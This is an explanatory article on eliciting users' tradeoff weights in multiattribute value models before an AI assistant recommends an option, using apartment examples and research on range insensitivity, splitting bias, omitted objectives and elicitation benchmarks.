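# Eliciting a user's tradeoff weights before an AI system makes a recommendation

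## What a tradeoff weight is and when a recommendation depends on one

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they want, usually so that another person or a piece of software can choose or recommend for them. It gets difficult when the options differ in several respects. If one apartment is cheap but far from work and another is large but expensive, nobody can say which is better for a particular person without knowing how much of one thing that person would give up for another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value tradeoff as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall on another. Decision analysts have spent about fifty years working out how to obtain such judgments as numbers. An AI assistant faces the same task whenever a user asks which apartment to rent or which job to take.

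### The additive model

The standard model scores each option by adding up how good it is on each criterion. A criterion is a respect in which the options differ and about which the user cares, such as rent; much of the literature says "attribute". In the notation of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, the model is

v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on criterion i, such as a rent of €1,200. The value function vᵢ turns that level into a number from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 1 (the best). The tradeoff weight wᵢ sets how much criterion i counts in the total. Weights are never negative and sum to 1. Σ means "add over all the criteria", and v(x) is the option's overall score. The recommendation is the option with the highest score.

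Suppose a user is choosing an apartment on three criteria. Rent runs from €1,500 a month at worst to €900 at best, the commute from 55 minutes to 15, and floor area from 40 m² to 70 m². Each span is the criterion's range, and the improvement from the worst end to the best is its swing. Score each criterion from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, and assume the value functions are linear, so that €100 off the rent adds the same value anywhere in the range. A rent of €1,200 is halfway between worst and best, so it scores 0.5. A 25-minute commute is 30 minutes better than the worst, out of a possible 40, so it scores 0.75. The user's weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.4 for the commute and 0.1 for size.

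| Apartment | Rent | Commute | Size | Values (rent, commute, size) | Score with the user's weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €900 | 55 min | 55 m² | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B | €1,200 | 25 min | 49 m² | 0.5, 0.75, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| C | €1,500 | 15 min | 70 m² | 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

B's score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.58. It wins narrowly, although it is not the best of the three on any single criterion. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a manual for British civil servants, warns that only the differences between scores are meaningful. Because zero marks the bottom of a range, 0.58 is not "16 per cent better" than 0.50.

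The straight lines are a simplification. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) describes a house buyer for whom a £40,000 saving is worth 50 points out of 100 when the price starts at £220,000, but only about 30 when it starts at £160,000. Curved value functions fit into the same formula, but they make the arithmetic harder to follow.

### What the weight measures

A weight measures the value of one criterion's swing relative to the other swings. The user's weights of 0.5 for rent and 0.4 for commute mean that cutting the rent from €1,500 to €900 is worth 1.25 times as much to them as cutting the commute from 55 minutes to 15. These weights don't measure how much money matters to them relative to time in general.

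Morton compares weights to exchange rates between currencies and gives their stricter name, scaling constants. Here the rent swing of €600 has a weight of 0.5, so a full unit of value is worth €1,200 a month. Each minute saved on the commute is worth 0.4/40, or 0.01 units, which is €12 a month. Each extra square metre is worth 0.1/30 units, or €4 a month. With these prices, the user can compare B and C without scores. Moving from B to C costs €300 a month more but saves ten minutes, worth €120, and adds 21 m², worth €84, so the user ends up €96 a month worse off.

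This conversion into money works because rent has a straight-line value function. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, point out that the usual willingness-to-pay method assumes a straight-line value function for money, and that this assumption can fail. In their example, a doctor weighing job offers might pay more to live in San Francisco if the salary were higher.

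An assistant that asks nothing about tradeoffs and weights the three criteria equally recommends C. Under the user's own weights, C is worth 0.08 less than B, which is again €96 a month. Analysts call this loss regret, meaning the value a person loses by receiving one option when another is better under their true weights. Most of the loss here comes from floor area. Equal weights imply that a minute of commuting is worth €15, close to the user's €12, but that a square metre is worth €20, when the user would pay €4.

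An importance rating is a number for how much a criterion matters, with no range stated, so it cannot supply these rates. Morton calls questions that ask for such ratings meaningless, even though people readily answer them. Nobody can say whether saving money is more important than saving lives without knowing how much money and how many lives. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a UK government guide, gives the example of choosing a family car. Most buyers would rate safety as highly important, but if every car on the list scores about the same for safety, the swing is negligible and the weight should be low too.

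The apartment weights work the same way. If rents ran only from €1,200 to €900, the rent swing would be half as large, and the same user, with unchanged tastes, would have weights of about 0.33, 0.53 and 0.13. People often fail to adjust their weights this way, an error researchers call range insensitivity.

### When adding up is legitimate

Summing the criteria's separate contributions assumes mutual preferential independence, which means that the way the user trades some criteria against each other doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. Smith and Dyer explain that with three or more criteria, an additive value function exists if and only if this condition holds. With only two, there is no third criterion to hold fixed, so the theory uses a related test on the tradeoffs themselves. Under mutual preferential independence, a user who would pay €120 a month to shorten a given commute by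 ten minutes in a 45 m² apartment must be willing to pay the same, from the same starting rent, in a 70 m² one.

Morton gives a case where the condition fails. A buyer would like a park or a swimming pool near the house, but once she has one, she cares less about the other. What she would pay for the pool therefore depends on whether there is a park, and an additive model would count nearly the same benefit twice for a house with both. Replacing the two criteria with one, facilities for exercise, solves the problem. The condition could also fail for an apartment hunter. If apartments above 60 m² have room for a desk, and the user would work from home most days if she had one, no single commute weight fits both the small apartments and the large ones.

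The Government Analysis Function tells readers to take notice when someone hesitates over a preference judgment and says "it depends" on another criterion. An assistant that presses for a number at that point will probably get one, but it will be hard to interpret.

Analysts rarely derive value functions from tradeoffs and instead ask about one criterion at a time, for example which rent lies halfway in value between €1,500 and €900. Smith and Dyer add that this shortcut requires a second condition, difference independence, which they think many practitioners overlook. It means that an improvement on one criterion is worth the same whatever the levels of the others.

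Their counterexample is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, its annual consumption (suitably scaled) and the square root of its length. Preferential independence holds because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but difference independence fails because better health is worth more in a longer life. If an analyst asks for the midpoint of quality between 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally answer 0.6, but the additive model needs a midpoint of about 0.45 to be correct. A model that adds up the natural answers may therefore rank the options wrongly, even though each answer was sincere. Smith and Dyer recommend checking both conditions by asking whether the tradeoff between two criteria depends on a third, and whether the value of improving one criterion depends on the levels of the others.

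### Options that need no weights

Suppose a fourth apartment, D, comes up at €1,250, with a 30-minute commute and 45 m². B is cheaper, closer and larger, so D cannot beat B under any weights, and an assistant can drop D without asking about tradeoffs. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. To check for dominance, an assistant needs to know only which direction the user prefers on each criterion, so curved value functions don't affect the result.

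The test needs a complete list of criteria. D might have a balcony, for example, that the list leaves out. The Government Analysis Function describes options that look dominated on their benefits but should stay under consideration because the analysis has not yet counted their cost.

As Morton notes, some options pass the test even though they can't score highest under any weights. For example, an apartment at €1,230, 37 minutes away, with 52 m² has values of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.4. None of A, B and C dominates it, since each is worse than it on at least one criterion. But the averages of A's and C's values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which are higher on all three criteria, so at least one of A and C must score above it under any weights.

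A, B and C can each win under some weights, so the choice among them depends on the user's answer. If the weight of size stays at 0.1 and the rest is split between rent and commute, B wins when the weight of rent is between about 0.39 and 0.52. C wins below that range, and A wins above it. The user's weight of 0.5 is close to the upper limit, so a small error could change the recommendation from B to A. That error would do little harm, though, because A is only 0.03 behind B under the user's weights, which is equivalent to €36 a month.

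### Hard limits and uncertain facts

In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) explain that weights in this model are compensatory, meaning that they determine how much a good level on one criterion can offset a poor level on another. They add that some other methods define "weight" differently, so a number from one method does not automatically carry over to another.

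Some requirements are absolute, so strengths elsewhere cannot make up for failing them. If the user cannot pay more than €1,400, C is ruled out regardless of its commute and floor area. A heavy weight on rent is a poor substitute for that limit, because C still scores 0.50 when rent carries half the total weight. The Government Analysis Function's guide allows analysts to screen out options beyond an absolute minimum or maximum before any weighting, but cautions against setting those bounds tighter than necessary.

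The caution applies to users too, since they can easily state a strong preference as a limit. A user who says "nothing over 50 minutes" rules out A. If B cost €50 more, A would be the best of the three apartments by the user's own weights, and the limit would still exclude it. Before applying such a limit, it seems worth asking whether a low enough rent would change the user's mind.

Uncertainty about the facts is different from uncertainty about the user's weights. Suppose B's listing gives an optimistic journey time of 25 minutes and the real journey takes 35. B's score then falls to 0.48, which moves it from first place to last. A becomes better than B once B's journey takes more than 28 minutes. Checking the timetable would reveal the error, but asking the user more about their weights would not. The Government Analysis Function likewise tells analysts to take performance figures from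 objective evidence or subject experts, and to ask decision-makers for their preferences.

Sometimes the user has to choose while the facts are still uncertain. The additive value model covers preferences among outcomes known for certain and leaves out the user's attitude to risk. For risky choices, analysts use a related approach, multiattribute utility theory, in which people compare gambles. Morton observes that many people find these comparisons confusing and irrelevant.

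### Whether the weights exist before anyone asks

Many psychologists doubt that people already have weights, like the 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 assumed so far, before anyone asks for them. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering rather than retrieves from memory. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often construct their preferences when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as the choice of a home or job. The main evidence is that supposedly equivalent questions get different answers. In one highway-safety problem, 67 per cent of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same choice.

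The economist Charles Plott took the opposing view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his "discovered preference hypothesis", people have coherent preferences that experience and incentives bring out. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) reports that tests he ran with colleagues often found inconsistencies that survived repeated practice with real incentives. But Slovic cites market experiments in which repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency did eliminate them. Someone who rents an apartment every few years gets little of that training. *The Synthesis of Preference* takes a middle position, accepting that people often construct preferences but arguing that a great many real-world ones are stable and that laboratory designs may exaggerate the effect.

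The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in letters that Sugden reprints, wrote that people who give conflicting answers can sometimes tell which one is closer to what they really want, but that in other cases they are dumbfounded and have no preference left to find. A good question from an assistant therefore measures a weight if the user already has one, and helps create it if not. Slovic borrows an image for the analyst's role in creating weights, comparing the analyst to an architect constructing a building rather than an archaeologist uncovering one. Sun and colleagues note that such elicited judgments can't be checked against an objectively verifiable value. "The user's true weights" can therefore mean, at most, the tradeoffs that the user would still endorse after thinking them through, and it takes experiments to find out how closely people's answers match those.

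## Settling which criteria to ask about

If a criterion is missing from the list, questions about tradeoffs cannot produce a weight for it, and the additive model treats its weight as zero. In the apartment example, B leads A by €36 a month. Suppose A's bedroom overlooks a courtyard and B's overlooks a tram line, and that the user would pay €50 a month for quiet but never thought to mention noise. A is then better by €14 a month, but asking more careful questions about rent, commute and size would not reveal this.

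### How much people leave out

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how often this happens. In three experiments, business students tried to list every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these matched something on their own list. A ticked objective with no match counted as an omission.

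| Decision | Participants | Ticked and already listed (average) | Ticked but left out (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, already chosen | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA programme, already chosen | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship, still to be chosen | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People left out more than half of the objectives they later called relevant, including important ones. In the first experiment, 71 per cent missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. The executive students ranked theirs a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. Of these students, 79 per cent had missed one of their top five and 35 per cent had missed the most important one.

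More time didn't solve the problem. The internship students had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed objectives that they later rated almost as highly as the ones they had listed (6.8 out of 9 on average, against 7.4). They gave a decoy the researchers had added only 2.9, so they were not approving everything they were shown.

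Keeney had seen much the same thing at Seagate Software. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and let them amend the results. The average executive had named 14 of the 39 specific objectives on the combined list, or 36 per cent.

The experiments probably overstate the number of separate criteria that people miss. The internship list had overlapping entries for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company. The ratings also came without ranges, so they do not show whether a missed objective would have changed anyone's choice. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of worse decisions. But when two options are as close as A and B, omitting one criterion can change which is chosen.

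### Drawing out the rest

The same three researchers then looked for remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010). They had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship, then try again after one of six prompts. Students who were simply asked to review their list added 0.55 objectives on average. Those told that people typically list less than half of their important objectives at the first attempt, and that the missing ones matter just as much, added 2.77. Students who got the same message and were also asked for at least nine more objectives added 4.87. Across all the prompts, students rated the additions about as important as their original entries.

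In another experiment, giving examples at the start did not help. Students choosing an MBA programme who first saw four sample objectives, three of them about reputation or rankings, missed 10.8 relevant objectives when writing their own, against 7.9 for students who saw no samples. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall. An assistant that opens with "What matters to you, for example rent, commute or size?" may well get those same three answers.

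Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list first, then try to roughly double it, and only then consult a checklist. An assistant can easily follow that order. It can ask an open question, point out that most people miss several things that matter to them, and ask for more before offering a checklist that includes noise, daylight, storage and the notice period.

### Splitting bias

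A longer list brings a different error, called splitting bias. When an analyst divides a criterion into parts, the parts together tend to receive more weight than the undivided criterion did. The classic demonstration is by Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. Their subjects weighted the same three objectives, described with three to six attributes in total, and gave significantly more weight to an objective when it was described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

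The apartment commute shows how this could alter a recommendation. Suppose the weight of 0.4 covers the whole journey, and an assistant now asks separately about travel time and the number of changes. A's journey has two changes, B's has one and C's has none. Suppose the user minds the second change three times as much as the first, so B scores 0.75 on changes, the same as on travel time. If the true weights of the two parts are 0.25 and 0.15, they still add up to 0.4, and splitting the commute should not affect any score.

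People's answers may not be so consistent. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains the bias by supposing that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. For example, a user might move only two-thirds of the way from equal weights to their true ones. With three criteria, the commute's weight would start at 1/3 and end at 0.38. Splitting the commute in two makes four criteria, so its parts would start at 1/4 each, or 1/2 together, and end at a combined 0.43.

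| | True weights | Answers with commute whole | Answers with commute split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Commute in total | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Size | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Score of B | 0.580 | 0.559 | 0.578 |
| Score of C | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.583 |

The split changes the recommendation from B to C, which is worth €96 a month less to this user, even though the apartments and the user's tastes are the same.

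Researchers disagree about whether the bias arises this way. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) analysed 61 environmental and energy decisions and found no general tendency towards equal weights. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) attributes the bias to people picking convenient numbers, often multiples of ten, that express little more than the order of their priorities. When the analyst rescales these numbers to sum to 1, each extra entry takes weight from all the others.

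Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, also object to inferring individual behaviour from group averages. Averaged over many people, weights tend to even out, so splitting one of three criteria in two will raise its share of the total from about a third to about half. That can happen even if some members of the group are perfectly consistent. Pöyhönen and colleagues found that splitting did change individuals' weights, but sometimes it lowered the weight of the divided criterion. An assistant therefore can't correct for the bias by taking a fixed amount off every criterion it has split.

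Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that splitting a criterion especially affects weights computed from a ranking alone, because these weights shift even when the user's answers are fully consistent. Rank-order-centroid weights, for example, come from a standard formula that gives each place in the ranking a fixed weight for a given number of criteria. If the user ranks rent first, the commute second and size third, the commute gets 0.28. If the commute is split into travel time and changes, and the user ranks rent, travel time, changes and size in that order, the two commute criteria get a total of 0.42.

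Warning people about the bias has had mixed results. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training in a real dispute over regulating a lake and river. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the local residents showed it. An assistant's users are probably more like the residents than the students.

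Some analysts ask people to weight the main headings before showing them the details underneath. For the apartment, that means asking about the whole journey, from 55 minutes with two changes to 15 minutes with none, before dividing its weight between time and changes. But people avoid giving a heading a very high or very low weight, so a criterion that stands alone under its heading can end up with too much weight. Marttunen and colleagues saw signs of this in their 61 cases. It seems safest to leave a criterion whole unless the options differ on its parts in ways that a single figure would not show.

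### Pruning the list

A longer list includes criteria that people might otherwise forget, but people tend to give weight to everything on it. Pöyhönen wants a list that covers everything relevant and is as small as possible. In practice, this means collecting a wide range of criteria and then cutting the list before asking for any weights.

Double counting is the first thing to look for. Suppose the user lists the commute and also "close to the office", and closeness matters only because it shortens the journey. If the user gives 50 points to rent, 40 to each of these and 10 to size, the commute in effect carries 0.57 of the total weight. If each apartment scores the same on distance as on travel time, C overtakes B by 0.64 to 0.63. A criterion split into parts can still be weighted correctly, because the parts can share the original 0.4, but a duplicate measures nothing separate and should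 be removed.

Decision analysts find duplicates by separating fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which help to achieve something else. They usually do this by asking why an item matters. If a user wants to be close to the office to get home earlier, closeness is a means to a shorter commute. Someone who wants to drop in at the office at weekends might have a different reason for wanting closeness, and it could then stay on the list. Bond and colleagues stress that the same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another, so an assistant has to ask rather than rely on a standard list.

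The assistant should also drop any criterion on which the options barely differ. If all three apartments are between four and six minutes' walk from a supermarket, the swing is two minutes and its true weight is close to zero. But the user who moves only two-thirds of the way from equal weights toward the true weights would give it about 0.08, which values those two minutes at €120 a month, given that user's stated weight for rent. The assistant can restore the criterion if a new listing is half an hour from the shops.

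### Criteria the user cannot judge yet

The methods above assume that people recognise what matters to them once somebody mentions it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that this often fails for people new to a subject. Someone buying a first pair of hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, and so cannot say how much they want. The three Stanford researchers built a model of such users called COPREF, short for "co-constructed preferences". It borrows three categories from information economics and sorts features by what a person needs before forming a preference:

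- *Search features* need only a question. Most people can state a budget or a size.
- *Experience features* need examples. The person knows what they like on seeing it, but not before.
- *Credence features* need an explanation. Few shoppers can choose between viscose and lyocell until somebody tells them how the fabrics differ.

A COPREF user starts the conversation with preferences on only a few features. A question from the assistant adds a preference on a search feature, an example can add one on an experience feature, and an explanation can add one on a credence feature. Examples and explanations also work for search features, but questions work only for search features, so asking a user about lyocell, for instance, will not produce a preference.

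To see whether real people resemble this model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help received it and then got the same question again.

No participant answered all ten questions without help. Of the participants, 56 per cent asked for only one kind of help, either examples or explanations, and 44 per cent asked for both. Examples led to a stated preference in 85 per cent of the cases where they were requested, and explanations did so in 75 per cent. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't look up in advance which help a given user will need.

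The researchers counted any preference a person wrote down after getting help as a success, and didn't check whether the person still held it later. Everyone who asked for help also got the kind they asked for. Some might have been able to answer without the help if they had simply been asked again, just as Bond's students found more objectives on a second attempt.

The researchers also built a benchmark, COSHOP, to see how well AI models help such users. It has 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each simulated user is based on a real customer's history and has a target item, which that customer bought or rated highly. The model talks with the simulated user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the preferences formed during the conversation. The attempt succeeds if the user picks the target.

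The highest score by any of the five models in any domain was 56 per cent, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached on clothes. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had the top scores on films, with 46 per cent, and books, with 20 per cent. The main difficulty was drawing out the user's preferences rather than searching. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to draw them out. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent with users who could answer any question, and 27.7 per cent with users who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

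The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features unprompted, even though their instructions summarised the theory. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm things they had already said. The examples often repeated features the user already knew about. When the researchers replaced the models' item descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

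*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) found a related weakness when it tested whether 21 models could discover how simulated users wanted things explained. The models asked an average of 1.42 questions out of the five allowed, and often missed the dimensions that mattered. Both studies tested an earlier generation of models, and developers have since released stronger ones.

COSHOP's design limits what it can show about real users. A language model simulates the customer, who always forms a preference after one suitable example or explanation and never changes it. A real person might like a fabric until they read the washing instructions. Saracay and colleagues note that these simplifications should make the task easier for the models. The way they sorted features for the simulated users is more troubling. They inferred the categories from purchase statistics, which made the author's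 name a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, although few real readers need a technical explanation to form a preference about a book's author.

COSHOP's biggest gap for studying tradeoff weights is that it doesn't include any. Each simulated user wants one particular item and prefers that item's features. A model gets no credit for finding something that costs a little more and suits the user better. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can help users discover which features they care about, but not whether it can learn how much of one feature they would give up for another.

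### When the user says "I don't know"

A user who says "I don't know" when asked about a criterion may not understand it, may need to see it before answering, or may never have thought about it. The assistant should find out which before it records anything. But if a user who understands the criterion says "I don't mind," the assistant can take it off the list.

If the user doesn't understand a criterion, the assistant should explain how it would affect their life. Suppose the user has no view on energy ratings, and B's poor rating means heating bills €40 a month higher than A's. After explaining this, the assistant can add the €40 to B's rent, which more than cancels B's €36 lead over A. The rating then hardly needs its own weight, and giving it one would count the same money twice.

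For a criterion like an open-plan kitchen, it helps more to show two listings that are alike in rent, commute and size but have different kitchens. This is consistent with the finding that sample objectives narrow what people think of, because Bond's students saw the samples before they had made their own lists. Here the user is already considering the criterion, and the examples help them decide how they feel about it.

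Sometimes the user still won't know, even after an explanation or examples. The assistant shouldn't then press for a number, or enter a zero or an average weight without saying so. It can instead tell the user how the answer would affect the recommendation, for example that B is the better choice unless a quiet bedroom is worth more than €36 a month to them. The user may find that easier to judge than a weight for noise, and if not, they at least know what the recommendation depends on.

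## Stating the range of each criterion

A tradeoff weight applies to a particular range, so an assistant needs to state where each criterion's scale starts and ends before it asks for weights. It must also keep track of those ranges afterwards, because the set of options changes during a search. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) quotes Keeney as calling too little attention to the range "the most common critical mistake".

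### How a weight should change with its range

Suppose a criterion's range shrinks from R to r. With a linear value function, an improvement of size d, such as €100 off the rent, used to add d/R to the criterion's value and now adds d/r. The user cares about the improvement as much as before, so its contribution to the total score should stay the same relative to the other criteria:

w′ × d/r = w × d/R, and therefore w′ = w × r/R

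Here w is the old weight and w′ is the new one before rescaling. If the range halves, the weight must halve. Dividing every weight by the new total then makes the weights sum to 1 again. This step changes all the weights, but not the ratios between the weights of criteria whose ranges stayed the same.

Suppose another tenant takes apartment C. The remaining rents are €900 and €1,200, so the assistant shortens the rent scale to fit them and leaves the commute and size scales unchanged. The rent range halves from €600 to €300, so the weight of rent also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25. With 0.4 for the commute and 0.1 for size, the weights now add up to 0.75. Dividing each by 0.75 gives 0.33 for rent, 0.53 for the commute and 0.13 for size.

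| | Rent | Commute | Size | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale and weights | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Shorter rent scale, corrected weights | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Shorter rent scale, old weights | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

B still wins with the corrected weights, still by €36 a month, but A wins easily with the old ones. A weight of 0.5 now stands for €300 instead of €600, which halves the model's estimate of what the user would pay for everything else, from €12 to €6 for a minute off the commute and from €4 to €2 for a square metre. Choosing A costs this user only €36 a month, but its score is so far ahead that nobody has a reason to check.

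Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive a more general rule that also covers curved value functions. The rule multiplies the old weight by the share of the old value scale that the new range covers. If lowering rent from €1,500 to €1,200 accounted for 0.7 of the value of the full rent swing, the remaining range covers 0.3 of it, and the weight of rent before rescaling would fall to 0.15 rather than 0.25.

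This arithmetic doesn't require asking the user another question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt mention a study of nuclear waste disposal in which experts had given weights for much wider ranges than the actual sites covered, so the analysts recalculated the weights. An assistant that has recorded the range behind each weight can do the same when a listing disappears. The errors occur when people have to adjust the weights themselves.

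### How much people adjust

Researchers measure the adjustment with the range sensitivity index. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, sets out the formula in an appendix. It starts by dividing the weight of the criterion whose range has changed by the sum of all the other weights. If this ratio is q₀ before the change and q after it, and the rule above requires q*, then

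index = (q − q₀) / (q* − q₀)

An index of 1 means the person adjusted the weight fully, and 0 means they didn't adjust it at all. A negative index means they moved it the wrong way. In the apartment example, q₀ is 0.5/0.5, or 1, and q* is 0.33/0.67, or 0.5. A user who lowers the weight of rent only to 0.43 has a ratio of about 0.75, so their index is 0.5.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students to weight six criteria for choosing an apartment and six for siting a liquefied natural gas plant. The students then repeated both tasks with a different range on one criterion. In the apartment task, the number of break-ins per year ran from 0 to 20 in one round and from 0 to 15 in the other. The instructions told students to take the ranges into account. Four students could not follow the procedure, which left 40 revised weights from the other 20. Nineteen weights moved in the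 right direction, but only one of these was correct, and most moved too little. Sixteen moved in the wrong direction and five did not change.

The required changes were small, typically less than 20 per cent, so ordinary variation between two answers could have hidden a weak effect. The researchers therefore gave 69 other students a simpler problem, with three cars that differed only in fuel economy and weight. The experimenter said that fuel economy counted twice as much as car weight, then asked what should happen if every car went twice as far on a gallon. The correct answer is that fuel economy should now count four times as much as car weight. Of the 34 students asked whether the weighting should change, 24 said no and five gave the right answer. The other 35 received instructions that called for a change, but 14 changed the weighting in the wrong direction and only seven in the right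 one.

Later experiments found more adjustment, though still not enough. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, found too little adjustment with both methods they tested, and less when people stated the ratios between weights directly than when the researchers estimated the weights by regression. Monat puts the average index in their data at 0.34.

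Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods of eliciting weights in two experiments. In an example that Baron describes, people weighed a job's starting salary, from $25,000 to $35,000, against its annual holiday, which ranged from 10 to 20 days for some judgments and from 5 to 25 for others. The wider range should have doubled the weight of holiday relative to salary. When people rated importance directly, the relative weight did not increase. It came closer to doubling with swing weighting, in which people score one improvement against another, and with the tradeoff procedure, in which they adjust one improvement until it matches another. According to Monat, the index of range sensitivity was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for tradeoffs.

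Suppose C is no longer available and the user reweights rent according to each degree of sensitivity in turn, keeping the ratio between the commute and size weights the same.

| Index | Where the figure comes from | Weight of rent | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Direct ratings (Fischer) | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 0.34 | Average (von Nitzsch and Weber) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
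| 0.62 | Swing weights (Fischer) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 0.78 | Highest tradeoff figure (Fischer) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1 | Full adjustment | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

B ranks first only if the index is above 0.88, higher than any of Fischer's figures. This case is demanding because A and B were close to begin with and the rent range halved. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found that the students' faulty revisions changed the best option in only three of 40 cases, although the range changes in that study were smaller. Insensitivity is most harmful when the range of a heavily weighted criterion narrows sharply, as it does for rent here.

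### Why comparing improvements helps

Fischer explains the differences between methods with his value comparison hypothesis. The more a task makes people compare value differences across criteria, the more their weights respond to the ranges. A user can rate the importance of rent by thinking about money in general, without looking at the figures. The figures are harder to ignore when the user has to compare €600 off the rent with 40 minutes off the commute.

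The tradeoff procedure leaves even less for the user to adjust. If the user says that ten minutes off the commute is worth €120 a month, the weights can be calculated from that answer and the ranges. In principle, the index should then be 1, but it falls short because people are also insensitive to the size of the change in the question. Someone who would pay €120 for ten minutes might offer only €200 for thirty, and the two answers imply different weights. Baron cites a study of car safety devices in which people would pay only about 20 per cent more for three times the reduction in risk. In an experiment with Greene, he reduced the problem further by letting people choose both amounts. For example, they named an increase in taxes and a loss of new parkland that seemed equally large to them.

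In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, Lin (2013) reached similar results with the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare the importance of criteria two at a time. The weights it produced responded less to ranges than swing weights or tradeoff weights did, even in a "bottom-up" version meant to reduce the bias. Comparing criteria in pairs is evidently not enough to make weights reflect the ranges if people compare the criteria in general terms.

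Few researchers seem to have tested stated weights in this way since Lin. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) lists the experiments on range insensitivity, and Lin's is the most recent. Researchers now mostly study choices instead.

### What should stay the same

A criterion's weight should change when its range changes, but the exchange rate between criteria should stay the same. If a minute off the commute is worth €12 a month to the user, it should still be worth €12 a month after C is removed. In experiments that measure exchange rates, participants are therefore correct if their rates don't change when the range does.

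This affects how to read Beattie and Baron (1991). Monat counts it as evidence of range insensitivity because five of its six experiments found no effect of range. But Baron later explained that participants rated options that varied on two criteria, and that he and Beattie then worked out how much of one criterion people would give up for the other. That rate stayed constant in most cases, so the participants were consistent. The exceptions were mostly scales that had little meaning on their own, such as exam marks, which people reasonably judged by comparing them with one another.

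Less reassuringly, Mellers and Cooke (1994) found that exchange rates shifted with the range, even for something as concrete as an apartment's distance from campus. Baron then found that exchange rates also depend on the size of the numbers. He asked 53 people how much more they would pay to buy a product 30 minutes away instead of an hour and a half away. Their answers averaged about $16 per hour saved for a $90 CD player and $29 for a $270 television, although the journeys were the same. People seem to judge an amount of money as a proportion of the price, so for an apartment it is better to state a saving as €100 a month than as 10 per cent off.

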